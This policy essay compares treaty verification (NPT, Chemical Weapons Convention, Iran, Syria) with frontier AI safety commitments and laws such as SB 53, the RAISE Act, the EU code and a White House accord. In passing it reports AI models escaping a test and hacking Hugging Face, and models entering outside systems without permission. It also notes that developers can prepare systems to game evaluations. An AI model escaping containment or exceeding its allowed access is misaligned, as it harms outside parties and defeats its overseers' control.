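# Checking a Shared Safety Standard When Signatories Differ in What They Can Disclose

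## What signatories have to show, and why some can show less

Agreements on dangerous technologies usually pair a rule with some way of checking it. The rule might be a ban on nuclear weapons, or a company's pledge to test an AI model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Verification means testing whether a signatory keeps the rule, using evidence that the signatory does not wholly control. A signatory here is any state or company that has accepted the standard by treaty, law or voluntary pledge. Signatories that accept the same wording may still differ greatly in how much they can show a checker (their disclosure capacity), and that can affect the outcome as much as whether they keep the rule.

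For example, South Africa and Iraq both belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and had both run secret nuclear weapons programmes, but neither had one left by the mid-1990s. Kelley (2023), a former inspector in both countries, describes the two cases in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*. South Africa had built seven nuclear explosive devices and secretly dismantled them by 1991. In 1993 its government admitted this and invited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that checks nuclear material worldwide, to visit every site involved. The physical evidence was poor because the devices and most of the records were gone, but a few experts resolved the question through cooperative visits. The inspection operation in Iraq was far larger and quasi-military, and the government resisted it for years. When Iraq cooperated in 2003, the IAEA thoroughly documented that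 no nuclear programme existed, but the invasion still went ahead.

South Africa had less documentation than Iraq but got a better result, largely because other governments understood why it was disclosing and accepted the explanation. It even kept its highly enriched uranium, under ordinary inspection, whereas the IAEA removed tonnes of material from Iraq.

### Will not, may not, cannot

A signatory may disclose little because it has something to hide, or because law, military secrecy or trade secrets forbid it to disclose more. It may also lack the staff, records or legislation to produce a report.

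Verification exists mainly to catch signatories that refuse to disclose what they could. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons despite the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspection process. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) credits defectors with exposing the programme. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) argues that Iraq's leaders were trapped between 1991 and 2003, because further revelations about their weapons made the lifting of sanctions unlikely and continued denial also blocked it. A government in that position may keep hiding activities it has already stopped.

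Signatories can have honest reasons for secrecy. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, gives the usual ones: states fear that rivals will exploit weaknesses in their industrial or military systems, and companies fear losing the insights behind their competitive advantage. Secrecy sometimes also serves the standard itself. Libya, which gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, held drawings for an explosive device, and showing them to a full team of inspectors would have spread knowledge that the NPT is meant to contain. Kelley recounts that governments agreed on two inspectors with suitable clearances, both from countries that already had nuclear weapons. When the secret is a machine or a room, inspectors are usually given managed access, meaning that they inspect under agreed limits, such as having some equipment shrouded.

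Signatories that cannot report get less attention. Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that states often depart from treaties without deliberately deciding to violate them, and they think other reasons are more common. This is a judgement, and they concede that nobody can measure the general level of compliance. Guinea and Somalia, for example, brought their basic NPT inspection agreements into force only in 2026, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), a speech to the IAEA's Board. Neither has known nuclear ambitions, and a shortage of officials and laws seems a likelier explanation for the delay than concealment. War can also limit what a capable state can show. Ukraine cooperates with the IAEA, but conditions outside its control keep inspectors from some of the material it declared earlier.

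These causes can overlap. Braut-Hegghammer finds that pervasive "principal-agent problems", the difficulty leaders have in getting subordinates to do what they want, made Iraq's dilemma worse, so some of what looked like refusal may have been weak control. A signatory can also create its own legal barrier to disclosure. In July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, whose director general replied that nothing could suspend the agreement. When a signatory passes a secrecy law after accepting the duty to disclose, it is hard to tell whether it is legally barred from disclosing or unwilling to disclose.

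### Why the checker sees the same silence

Whatever the cause, the checker is left without a report or without access to a site. Iran is the clearest current example. Israel and the United States bombed several of its nuclear facilities in June 2025. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for safety, and Iran has since given the agency neither a report on the bombed sites nor access to them.

Iran gives both legal and practical reasons for not allowing normal inspection. In February 2026, it told the IAEA that such inspection had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026). By November, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), Iran was also citing American threats of further attack and the need to keep information about its programme confidential. *West presses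 Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling" and say that no technical reason prevents access.

Some of the evidence weakens the claim that Iran cannot give inspectors access, though it doesn't establish that Iran is unwilling to. The IAEA lists 13 declared facilities that the June 2025 strikes did not affect, including three units of the Bushehr power plant. In the months before the agency's June 2026 report, inspectors got into Bushehr and nowhere else. Damage from the strikes cannot explain why the other ten facilities stayed closed to inspectors, but fear of new strikes might, and so might fear that inspection data would help someone choose targets.

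The meaning of a missing report depends on the other evidence available. Ukraine, like Iran, once declared material that inspectors can no longer reach. The European Union attributes Iran's gap to a persistent lack of cooperation and Ukraine's to circumstances. The EU is hardly neutral about either country, but the IAEA's findings also differ. The IAEA found enough elsewhere in Ukraine to draw its ordinary annual conclusion for 2025, with no sign of a proliferation concern. It could draw no conclusion about the material at several Iranian facilities.

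Silence is weaker evidence of a breach when more honest signatories are also silent. Suppose that five of 100 signatories are in breach and all five stay silent. If five of the 95 honest ones are also silent, a silent signatory has a 5 in 10 chance of being in breach. If secrecy and understaffing keep 45 of the honest ones silent, the chance falls to 5 in 50. Anything that lets honest signatories report, such as training or a form of inspection that protects their secrets, therefore makes the remaining silence stronger evidence of a breach.

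### Uniform norm, uniform evidence, uniform assurance

People who call for a uniform standard can mean different things by it. A uniform norm means that every signatory has the same duty. Uniform evidence means that every signatory supplies the same kinds of proof and undergoes the same checks. Uniform assurance means equal confidence that the checks would have found a breach by any signatory.

Suppose two countries accept the same ban on making a certain chemical. The first has one plant that could make it, and the second has 200. If inspectors visit one randomly chosen plant in each country every year, both countries supply the same evidence. But if each country is cheating at one plant, the inspectors are certain to visit that plant in the first country and have a 1 in 200 chance of visiting it in the second. They would have to visit 100 different plants in the second country to raise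 that chance to a half, so it would have to supply more evidence than the first. If the second country also closes 40 plants to inspectors on grounds of military secrecy, visiting all the other 160 would raise the chance to only 80 per cent.

Equal evidence gives equal assurance only when signatories are alike, and they rarely are. A standard can also set a norm without verifying compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention more or less does this, since its members share information voluntarily and no standing body inspects them.

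### The three regimes

The NPT, in force since 1970, binds nearly every state, but their duties differ. Five recognised nuclear-weapon states keep their arsenals, while the others promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. Each of these other states must also conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which puts all its nuclear material under IAEA safeguards (accounting, inspection and monitoring). Most have also accepted an additional protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and access so it can look for undeclared activities. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 138 states with both.

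Diverting nuclear material to weapons is a breach, but so is failing to report or cooperate. In June 2025 the IAEA's 35-nation Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate over undeclared material and locations, which did not require proof of a bomb. The IAEA cannot punish anyone itself, but the Board can refer such a case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

The NPT gives very uneven assurance. For 2025, the IAEA reached its strongest finding for 75 states. This finding, called the "broader conclusion", is that all nuclear material in a state remained in peaceful activities. The European Union notes that the IAEA was still evaluating another 63 states that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force. In its account of 2024, the IAEA could vouch only for the declared material of the states it was then still evaluating.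 It draws no conclusion about states that still have the original version of the small quantities protocol, which suspends many duties for countries with little or no nuclear material. Thirteen states still had that version in mid-2025.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a more uniform norm because no class of members may keep its weapons. It had 193 member states in December 2025, according to SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats*. Members may not develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and must destroy any they have. They formally declare their relevant activities, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks these declarations through routine inspections. A member that suspects another can also request a challenge inspection. According to Wasil and colleagues, this can happen within 12 hours of notice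 and cannot be refused.

By 2023 the OPCW had overseen the destruction of every declared chemical weapons stockpile in the world, but this did not cover any weapons that members had not declared. Syria joined in 2013 and declared a chemical weapons programme, which seemed to have been eliminated under OPCW supervision by 2016. OPCW investigators later proved that Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014.

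No treaty of this kind covers frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Many of them have instead published a frontier safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for (help with making biological weapons, say) and what it will do if it finds them. Each company writes its own framework and can revise it. Current commitments differ between companies, and some are now backed by law. The company's own staff and the outside evaluators it lets in do most of the checking. Harack found that, as of April 2026, those evaluators generally had only "black box" access, meaning they could put questions to a model and read its answers but could not inspect its training data, its algorithms or its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). In the simplest sense, a company commits a breach when it fails to do what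 it promised in its framework, but no international body has the authority to declare one.

### Where the comparison is weak

Because inspectors can weigh uranium, two governments that distrust each other can still base their arguments on the same figure. Just before the June 2025 strikes, the IAEA put Iran's stock of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent at 440.9 kilograms, of which it had verified 432.9. The agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as roughly the amount at which one bomb becomes possible. At 60 per cent enrichment, Iran's stock would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or ten to eleven times that amount, which fits the IAEA director general's public estimate of as many as ten bombs. Under IAEA guidelines, inspectors should normally verify such material every month, the Associated Press reports.

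AI has no such unit. A model's score on a test of dangerous capability depends on the test, how hard the evaluator works to draw out the capability, and the version of the model. A developer may replace that version within months, or change the filters around it in an afternoon. No agreed level of capability marks a breach, and because frameworks differ, the same conduct could break one company's promises but not another's. Harack adds a problem with no real nuclear counterpart: a developer who knows a test's content in advance can prepare a system to pass it while defeating its purpose.

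Precise measurement has not always been enough to verify compliance with weapons treaties. The IAEA once knew the size of Iran's enriched uranium stock to a tenth of a kilogram, but now cannot say how large it is or where it is. Syria left items out of its declaration, and measuring the declared items more precisely would not have revealed them. The weapons treaties are therefore a poor guide to setting thresholds for AI, but a much better one to handling secrets, helping signatories that cannot report, and deciding what to infer when a report does not arrive.

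## What frontier AI developers have agreed to and what they disclose

The duties of frontier AI developers come from a patchwork of pledges and laws, most of them less than two years old. These are the main ones:

| Commitment | Date | Who accepts it | What adds duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | May 2024 | 16 companies at first | Nothing | None |
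| Chinese AI Safety Commitments | December 2024 | 17 Chinese companies at first | Nothing | None |
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | Companies that sign, though the law behind it binds others too | More than 10²⁵ training operations | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | Developers above 10²⁶ training operations | Revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation |
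| New York's RAISE Act | In force 1 January 2027 | Developers above 10²⁶ training operations | Revenue above $500 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House Accord | September 2026 | Six US companies | Nothing | None |

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### The Seoul pledges and their Chinese counterpart

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text and the list of companies, which included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Samsung, the Emirati firm G42 and China's Zhipu.ai. All 16 took on the same duties, whatever their size. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025, that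 would set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not bring the risks below its thresholds.

Companies could choose their own thresholds, provided that outsiders or staff could in principle tell when a model had crossed one. They could withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They were still supposed to share more of that information with trusted bodies such as their home governments, "as appropriate". They could change their approach if they published their reasons.

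More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the British government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Publishing a framework is the easiest duty to check. In December 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve companies with a published frontier safety policy, including ten of the original 16 signatories. The six missing from METR's list were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. They faced no formal consequence because the commitments include no penalties and no designated checker.

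In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek and Zhipu.ai, signed AI Safety Commitments drawn up by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a trade body with close ties to the government. They promised to set up safety teams, test models by attacking them (red-teaming), protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about what their models can do. These commitments overlap a good deal with the Seoul commitments, but they contain nothing like the Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risks exceed a threshold.

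China's binding rules are stricter than the pledge, but they mostly cover different things. A company offering a chatbot to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Much of the assessment concerns what the chatbot may say. A Chinese developer may therefore have disclosed a fair amount to its government while publishing little.

### The European code

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Signing it is one accepted way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which places legal duties on every company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market. Companies that don't sign must show compliance another way. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security.

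The AI Act says every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and provide some documentation, and it places stricter requirements on models that carry "systemic risk." Open-source developers are exempt from most of the documentation unless their model is in this stricter tier. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also add a model trained with less computation to the tier, and a company can argue that its model doesn't belong there.

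The code's safety chapter applies only to the heavier tier. Signatories write a safety and security framework, send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, usually bring in independent outside evaluators, and report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. Most of this information goes to the AI Office. Signatories publish summaries only where doing so would help assess or reduce the risk, so the public may know less about a compliant company than the regulator does. Small and mid-sized companies may comply in simpler ways. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

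### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the enacted text. The law covers any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

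An Nvidia H100 chip running at about 40 per cent of its peak speed performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Reaching California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million chip-hours, or some $140 million at $2 an hour. Efficient developers can train capable models with much less computation. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, uses 37 billion parameters for each token, or fragment of text, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of Europe's.

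All frontier developers in California have the same minimum duties. When they release a new model, they must publish a report giving their website, a way to contact them, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. The report could fit on one page, and none of the required information concerns danger. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, or retaliate against safety staff who report dangers.

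Large developers must do much more. They must publish a framework covering ten topics, including capability thresholds, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models inside the company. They must follow it, review it every year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. Their release reports must summarise their risk assessments and results and state how far outside evaluators were involved, though the law does not require them to involve any. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. These summaries are the only regular reports that cover models a company uses but never releases.

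The law requires all frontier developers to report incidents, but the $1 million civil penalty for failing to report applies only to large developers.

The law lets any frontier developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, an exception that could matter for military work.

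New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, copies most of this. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates the first signature to December 2025 and the amendment that produced the final version to 27 March 2026. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses the same thresholds and the same two tiers as SB 53, and it too fines only large developers for breaking the main duties. But it's stricter in several places:

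- Frontier developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, counted from when they determine that one has happened or have good reason to believe so.
- Large developers must file a disclosure statement naming their owners and contacts, renew it every two years, and pay a share of the regulator's costs. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day.
- The regulator must agree to any change in the three-month schedule for reporting internal risks. In California the company only has to give notice.
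- The regulator can add reporting requirements by making rules.

New York's RAISE Act exempts accredited colleges and universities doing academic research, an exemption that SB 53 lacks. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the Department of Financial Services has already opened registration for large developers, and that the attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November.

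The March amendment changed which developers count as large. The version signed in December 2025 counted those that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final version uses revenue instead. It also cuts the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million, according to MoFo's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

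The two tests can classify the same company differently. A start-up with no revenue that spends $400 million of its investors' money on training would easily have met the spending test, but under the revenue test it has to produce only the short release report and meet the other common duties. Revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a company can afford to comply, but a poor one of how dangerous its model might be. California's legislature seems aware of this. In its findings, it accepts that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future, and from January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions. The department must consider whether outsiders could verify that a company is above the threshold, which is difficult when the threshold is a count of training operations that only the developer holds.

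In 2026, OpenAI's models exposed a different gap when they escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the hack, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers that omission a mistake. Under the law, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An incident in which a model deceives its developer can also qualify, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company may not meet any of these conditions.

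OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In November the state announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The thresholds and duties given here are those of the 2025 act.

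### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Later White House statements name SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February 2026. Amazon and Microsoft, which both signed the Seoul commitments, are not on the list.

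*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control in the two-page accord. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently, and a committee of independent directors receives all their reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems. All six companies accept all four layers, so the accord sets the same minimum for each. It creates no new regulatory requirements, but Trump called it morally binding.

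The accord got its first deadlines when the companies met administration officials on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by that date, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

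Outsiders will be able to check some of this easily, such as whether a company has hired an auditor, but they'll find it much harder to learn what the auditor found. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges set no date for the auditors to finish, and in Mascellino's account of the four layers, the reports go to the company's own board. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. That seems right as far as the December dates go, because each company writes the "minimum internal standards" it must then meet.

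### Scoring the disclosure

Two indexes try to measure how much the companies show. They ask different questions, so their rankings should not be expected to match.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by academics at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. These cover the data, labour and computing used to build a model, the model itself, and how people use it. The researchers work from public documents and reports that cooperating companies prepare for them. The December 2025 edition scored 13 companies. IBM scored highest, with 95 out of 100, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. The average was about 40, down from 58 in 2024.

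Some of that fall may come from changes in the index. The researchers revised the indicators between the two editions and added companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI, so the averages aren't directly comparable. When the first edition appeared in 2023, EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, argued that many indicators measured how well a company documented a commercial product, which put open research projects at a disadvantage. The index also weights every indicator equally, so a company can gain as much by disclosing its energy use as by disclosing a test for biological weapons risk. IBM has the highest score in the index even though it has no entry in METR's December 2025 list of frontier safety policies.

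The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes the AI Safety Index. It collects evidence from public sources and a company questionnaire, and a panel of outside experts gives each company US-style letter grades. The December 2025 edition covered eight companies with 35 indicators in six areas. Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+ (2.67 on a scale where an A is 4), just ahead of OpenAI. Alibaba had the lowest, a D− (0.98). DeepSeek, Meta, xAI and Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai) each got a D. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses humans.

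These grades depend on the judgement of a small panel chosen by an advocacy group, and another panel could weigh the same evidence differently. They also mix conduct with disclosure, so a company that runs good tests but publishes nothing looks to the panel much like one that runs no tests. This particularly affects Chinese developers, because their regulator doesn't expect them to publish frameworks, a difference in norms that the institute has acknowledged. A low grade for DeepSeek is good evidence that outsiders can't see much, but weaker evidence about what the company does internally.

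### Three developers on the same four items

The spread is easier to see in individual companies. Anthropic, a leading closed developer, publishes a lot. xAI had a short frontier safety framework in August 2025. DeepSeek releases its weights openly and had no such framework at the end of 2025. The table describes that period, except for Anthropic's incidents, which date from 2026.

| | Anthropic | xAI | DeepSeek |
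|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Defined levels of ability to help make weapons or to automate AI research | Limits on how often a model answers dangerous requests, and on how often it lies in a test | None published |
| Evaluation results | Long report with each major model | Short report on Grok 4, about six weeks after release | Safety tests of R1 in a journal article, about eight months after release |
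| Security measures | Published standard meant to stop most thieves who lack a state's resources | Brief statement of a similar aim | Does not apply to released weights, which anyone can download |
| Incident reporting | Disclosed four cases of models entering outside systems without permission | Promise to alert law enforcement to imminent threats | No public procedure, though Chinese rules require companies to report serious cyber incidents to the authorities |

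Mascellino reports Anthropic's four cases and similar disclosures by OpenAI and Meta. A company that discloses incidents looks worse in the news than one that stays quiet, so a count of published incidents reflects openness as much as safety. Blank cells can also mean different things, as the DeepSeek column shows. DeepSeek has no published threshold, either because it hasn't written one or because it hasn't made it public. It has no standard for protecting its released weights from theft because anyone can already download them. For released weights, the relevant question is how easily someone can remove the safeguards after downloading the model, which a "security" heading normally wouldn't cover.

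Even two filled cells may not be comparable. For biological weapons, the criterion in Anthropic's framework was whether a model could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make one. In Meta's February 2025 framework, it was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a particular catastrophic scenario. In xAI's, it was whether the model answered fewer than one in 20 restricted requests.

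A model that knows a great deal about pathogens but reliably refuses to discuss them could cross Anthropic's threshold, which is based on what a model is able to do, and still easily satisfy xAI's, which is based on how it answers. Meta could place the same model below its own threshold if a rival had already released an equally knowledgeable one, because the new model might not "uniquely" enable anything. All three companies could truthfully report that they had assessed biological risk, but a reader comparing their reports would learn very little about which model was more dangerous.

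Testing also varies, since one company may test a model before adding safeguards and another afterwards. The consequences of crossing a threshold range from extra security to a halt in development. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to cover the same ten topics, which makes gaps easier to spot, but the laws let each developer define its own thresholds and decide what to say on each topic.

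### When a signatory rewrites its own framework

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, was one of the earliest frontier safety frameworks. Its best-known promise was to pause training of more powerful models if Anthropic's safety measures could not keep up with the models' abilities. The promise applied regardless of what competitors did.

Anthropic removed it in February 2026. The third version of the policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moves most of the stricter safeguards for very capable models into the second group. Anthropic said it would still consider delaying development in some circumstances, such as when it believed it was ahead of other developers and the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to disclose more, through a public roadmap of safety goals and regular risk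 reports.

The company's main reason was competition. It argued that if careful developers stop and others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. It also said that testing had proved less conclusive than it had hoped, so it was often unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had been slow to act, and some of the strongest security measures looked out of reach for a single company.

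These reasons deserve some weight, because a promise that a company would not keep under pressure gives false assurance, and dropping it openly is better than quietly ignoring it. But the promise was supposed to hold up under competition. A commitment to pause that depends on rivals' actions will tend to lapse when the race is closest, which is probably when a pause would be most useful. Other companies had already moved in this direction. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

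A checker would struggle to say whether Anthropic broke its Seoul commitments. Anthropic agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below its thresholds, and a policy that depends on competitors is hard to reconcile with that. But the commitments also allow companies to change their approach if they publish their reasons, and Anthropic published its reasons when it changed its policy.

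California can penalise a large developer under SB 53 for failing to follow its own framework, which gives the developer a reason to promise less in that framework. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for California, so its pause commitment was in a voluntary policy that the state may never have been able to enforce. Had the commitment been in the compliance framework, Anthropic would have had to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of changing it. SB 53 does not require the state to approve such a change, or to find the justification convincing, before it takes effect.

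## Writing a minimum that every signatory must meet

Frontier AI developers mostly write their own safety duties and can change them later. The alternative is a common minimum, a set of duties that every signatory must meet whatever its size or circumstances. The Chemical Weapons Convention has one of the best-documented examples. Its members range in size from China to Tuvalu, and the OPCW counts each year how many of them meet each part of the minimum.

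### One ban for everyone

All members accept the same ban, which covers any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a briefing for students who simulate OPCW meetings, summarises the legal definition. A toxic chemical is any chemical, whatever its origin or method of production, whose action on living processes can kill people or animals, temporarily incapacitate them or permanently harm them.

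Waterworks use chlorine to disinfect drinking water, and the German army used it to kill soldiers at Ypres in 1915. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state may hold chlorine for its waterworks, but the same chlorine becomes a chemical weapon if the state intends to release it on people. The type and quantity must also fit the lawful purpose, so a government could not pass off a huge stock of nerve agent as research material. The convention lists certain chemicals in three "schedules", which determine what states must report and which plants get routine inspections, but the ban also covers poisons that are not listed.

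Because the ban depends on purpose, it doesn't go out of date when chemists invent something new, and no state can argue that its size exempts it. But inspectors can weigh a drum of chlorine and still not know what its owner means to do with it. A minimum that outsiders can check therefore also needs duties that leave visible evidence.

### Seven measures for a state with no chemical industry

A treaty binds governments, but prosecutors usually need a national law before they can charge a person. Japan, for example, had no law against making sarin in 1994, when the sect Aum Shinrikyo was producing it. Parliament passed one only after the sect's attack on the Tokyo underground in March 1995. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention obliges each member to extend the ban to people and companies through its own laws.

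In 2013 the members agreed on seven "initial measures". These are the minimum for a state that has no chemical weapons and no chemical plant that it would have to declare. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) gives the number of states that had reported each measure in full by 31 July 2025:

| Initial measure | What the state must do | States reporting it in full |
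|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Define the convention's main terms in its law | 148 for "chemical weapons", 139 for "purposes not prohibited" |
| Control of chemicals | Regulate toxic chemicals, and report imports and exports of those on the schedules | 133 to 136 for trade reporting, depending on the schedule |
| Prohibitions | Forbid people and companies to do what the convention forbids states to do | 153 for the general ban, 140 for extra rules on scheduled chemicals |
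| Penalties | Punish anyone who breaks those prohibitions | 150 for the general ban, 139 for the extra rules |
| Reach abroad | Apply the penalties to its own nationals wherever they are | 132 |
| Power to regulate | Let ministries issue the detailed rules | 142 |
| National Authority | Name an office to deal with the OPCW and other members | 192 |

Trade rules are relevant even to countries without chemical plants, because such countries still buy and ship chemicals. In its report on the convention's implementation in 2024, the OPCW (2025) found that 124 states took part in transfers of chemicals on the third schedule during 2023. Only 80 states had declared any facility, so more than 40 of the trading states had no declared plant.

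The National Authority is by far the most widely adopted measure, and only Somalia lacks one. A government can often name an office as its National Authority without going to parliament, whereas most of the other measures need legislation. The least adopted measure is applying the law abroad, which 132 states have done. All the measures are in place in 130 states. Dropping the least adopted one would barely raise that total, because only 133 states report full rules on trade in chemicals on the second schedule. At least 58 of the 63 incomplete states lack both measures. Their main problem is the lack of a proper chemical weapons law, which removing an item or two from the list wouldn't fix.

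### Additional measures and the end of the single template

A state with declarable facilities or chemical weapons must do more. Its laws must require companies to supply the information for its declarations, and require a license for any plant that makes chemicals on the first schedule, the most tightly controlled group. The laws must also give OPCW inspectors access to plants, require plant staff to support inspections, and protect the confidential information that inspectors collect. Which of these "additional measures" a state needs depends on what it has on its territory.

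Before 2013 the OPCW's secretariat measured national laws against criteria that members came to consider "obsolete and ineffective". The OPCW describes the change as a move from a "one-size-fits-all" approach to a "tailor-made" one. If a single template includes rules for inspecting factories, a Pacific island with no factories looks deficient for lacking a law it would never use. If the template leaves those rules out, a large chemical producer can look complete without them. Splitting the list lets the secretariat ask the island for seven items and expect it to meet all of them.

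The split also makes the second list harder to score. The secretariat classes 126 states as having at least one additional measure, far more than the 80 with declared facilities. Some states have adopted measures they may not need, while some with facilities have yet to report any, so neither 126 out of 193 nor 126 out of 80 is a compliance rate. The figure of 126 also conflicts with another in the same document, which records 159 states with full rules for initial declarations of industrial facilities, even though those rules are one of the additional measures. The 126 seems to be the secretariat's own judgement, and the 159 a count of what states reported.

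The seven initial measures apply to everyone, so their totals are easier to interpret.

### Counting laws by questionnaire

As of 31 July 2025, 166 of the OPCW's 193 members had reported some implementing legislation. Of these, 130 had laws covering all seven initial measures and 36 had laws covering only some. The other 27 had either said they had no law yet or not reported one. All 23 Eastern European members had complete laws, compared with 25 of 52 in Africa. Poverty can't fully explain the gaps, because Iceland, Andorra and San Marino also lacked complete laws.

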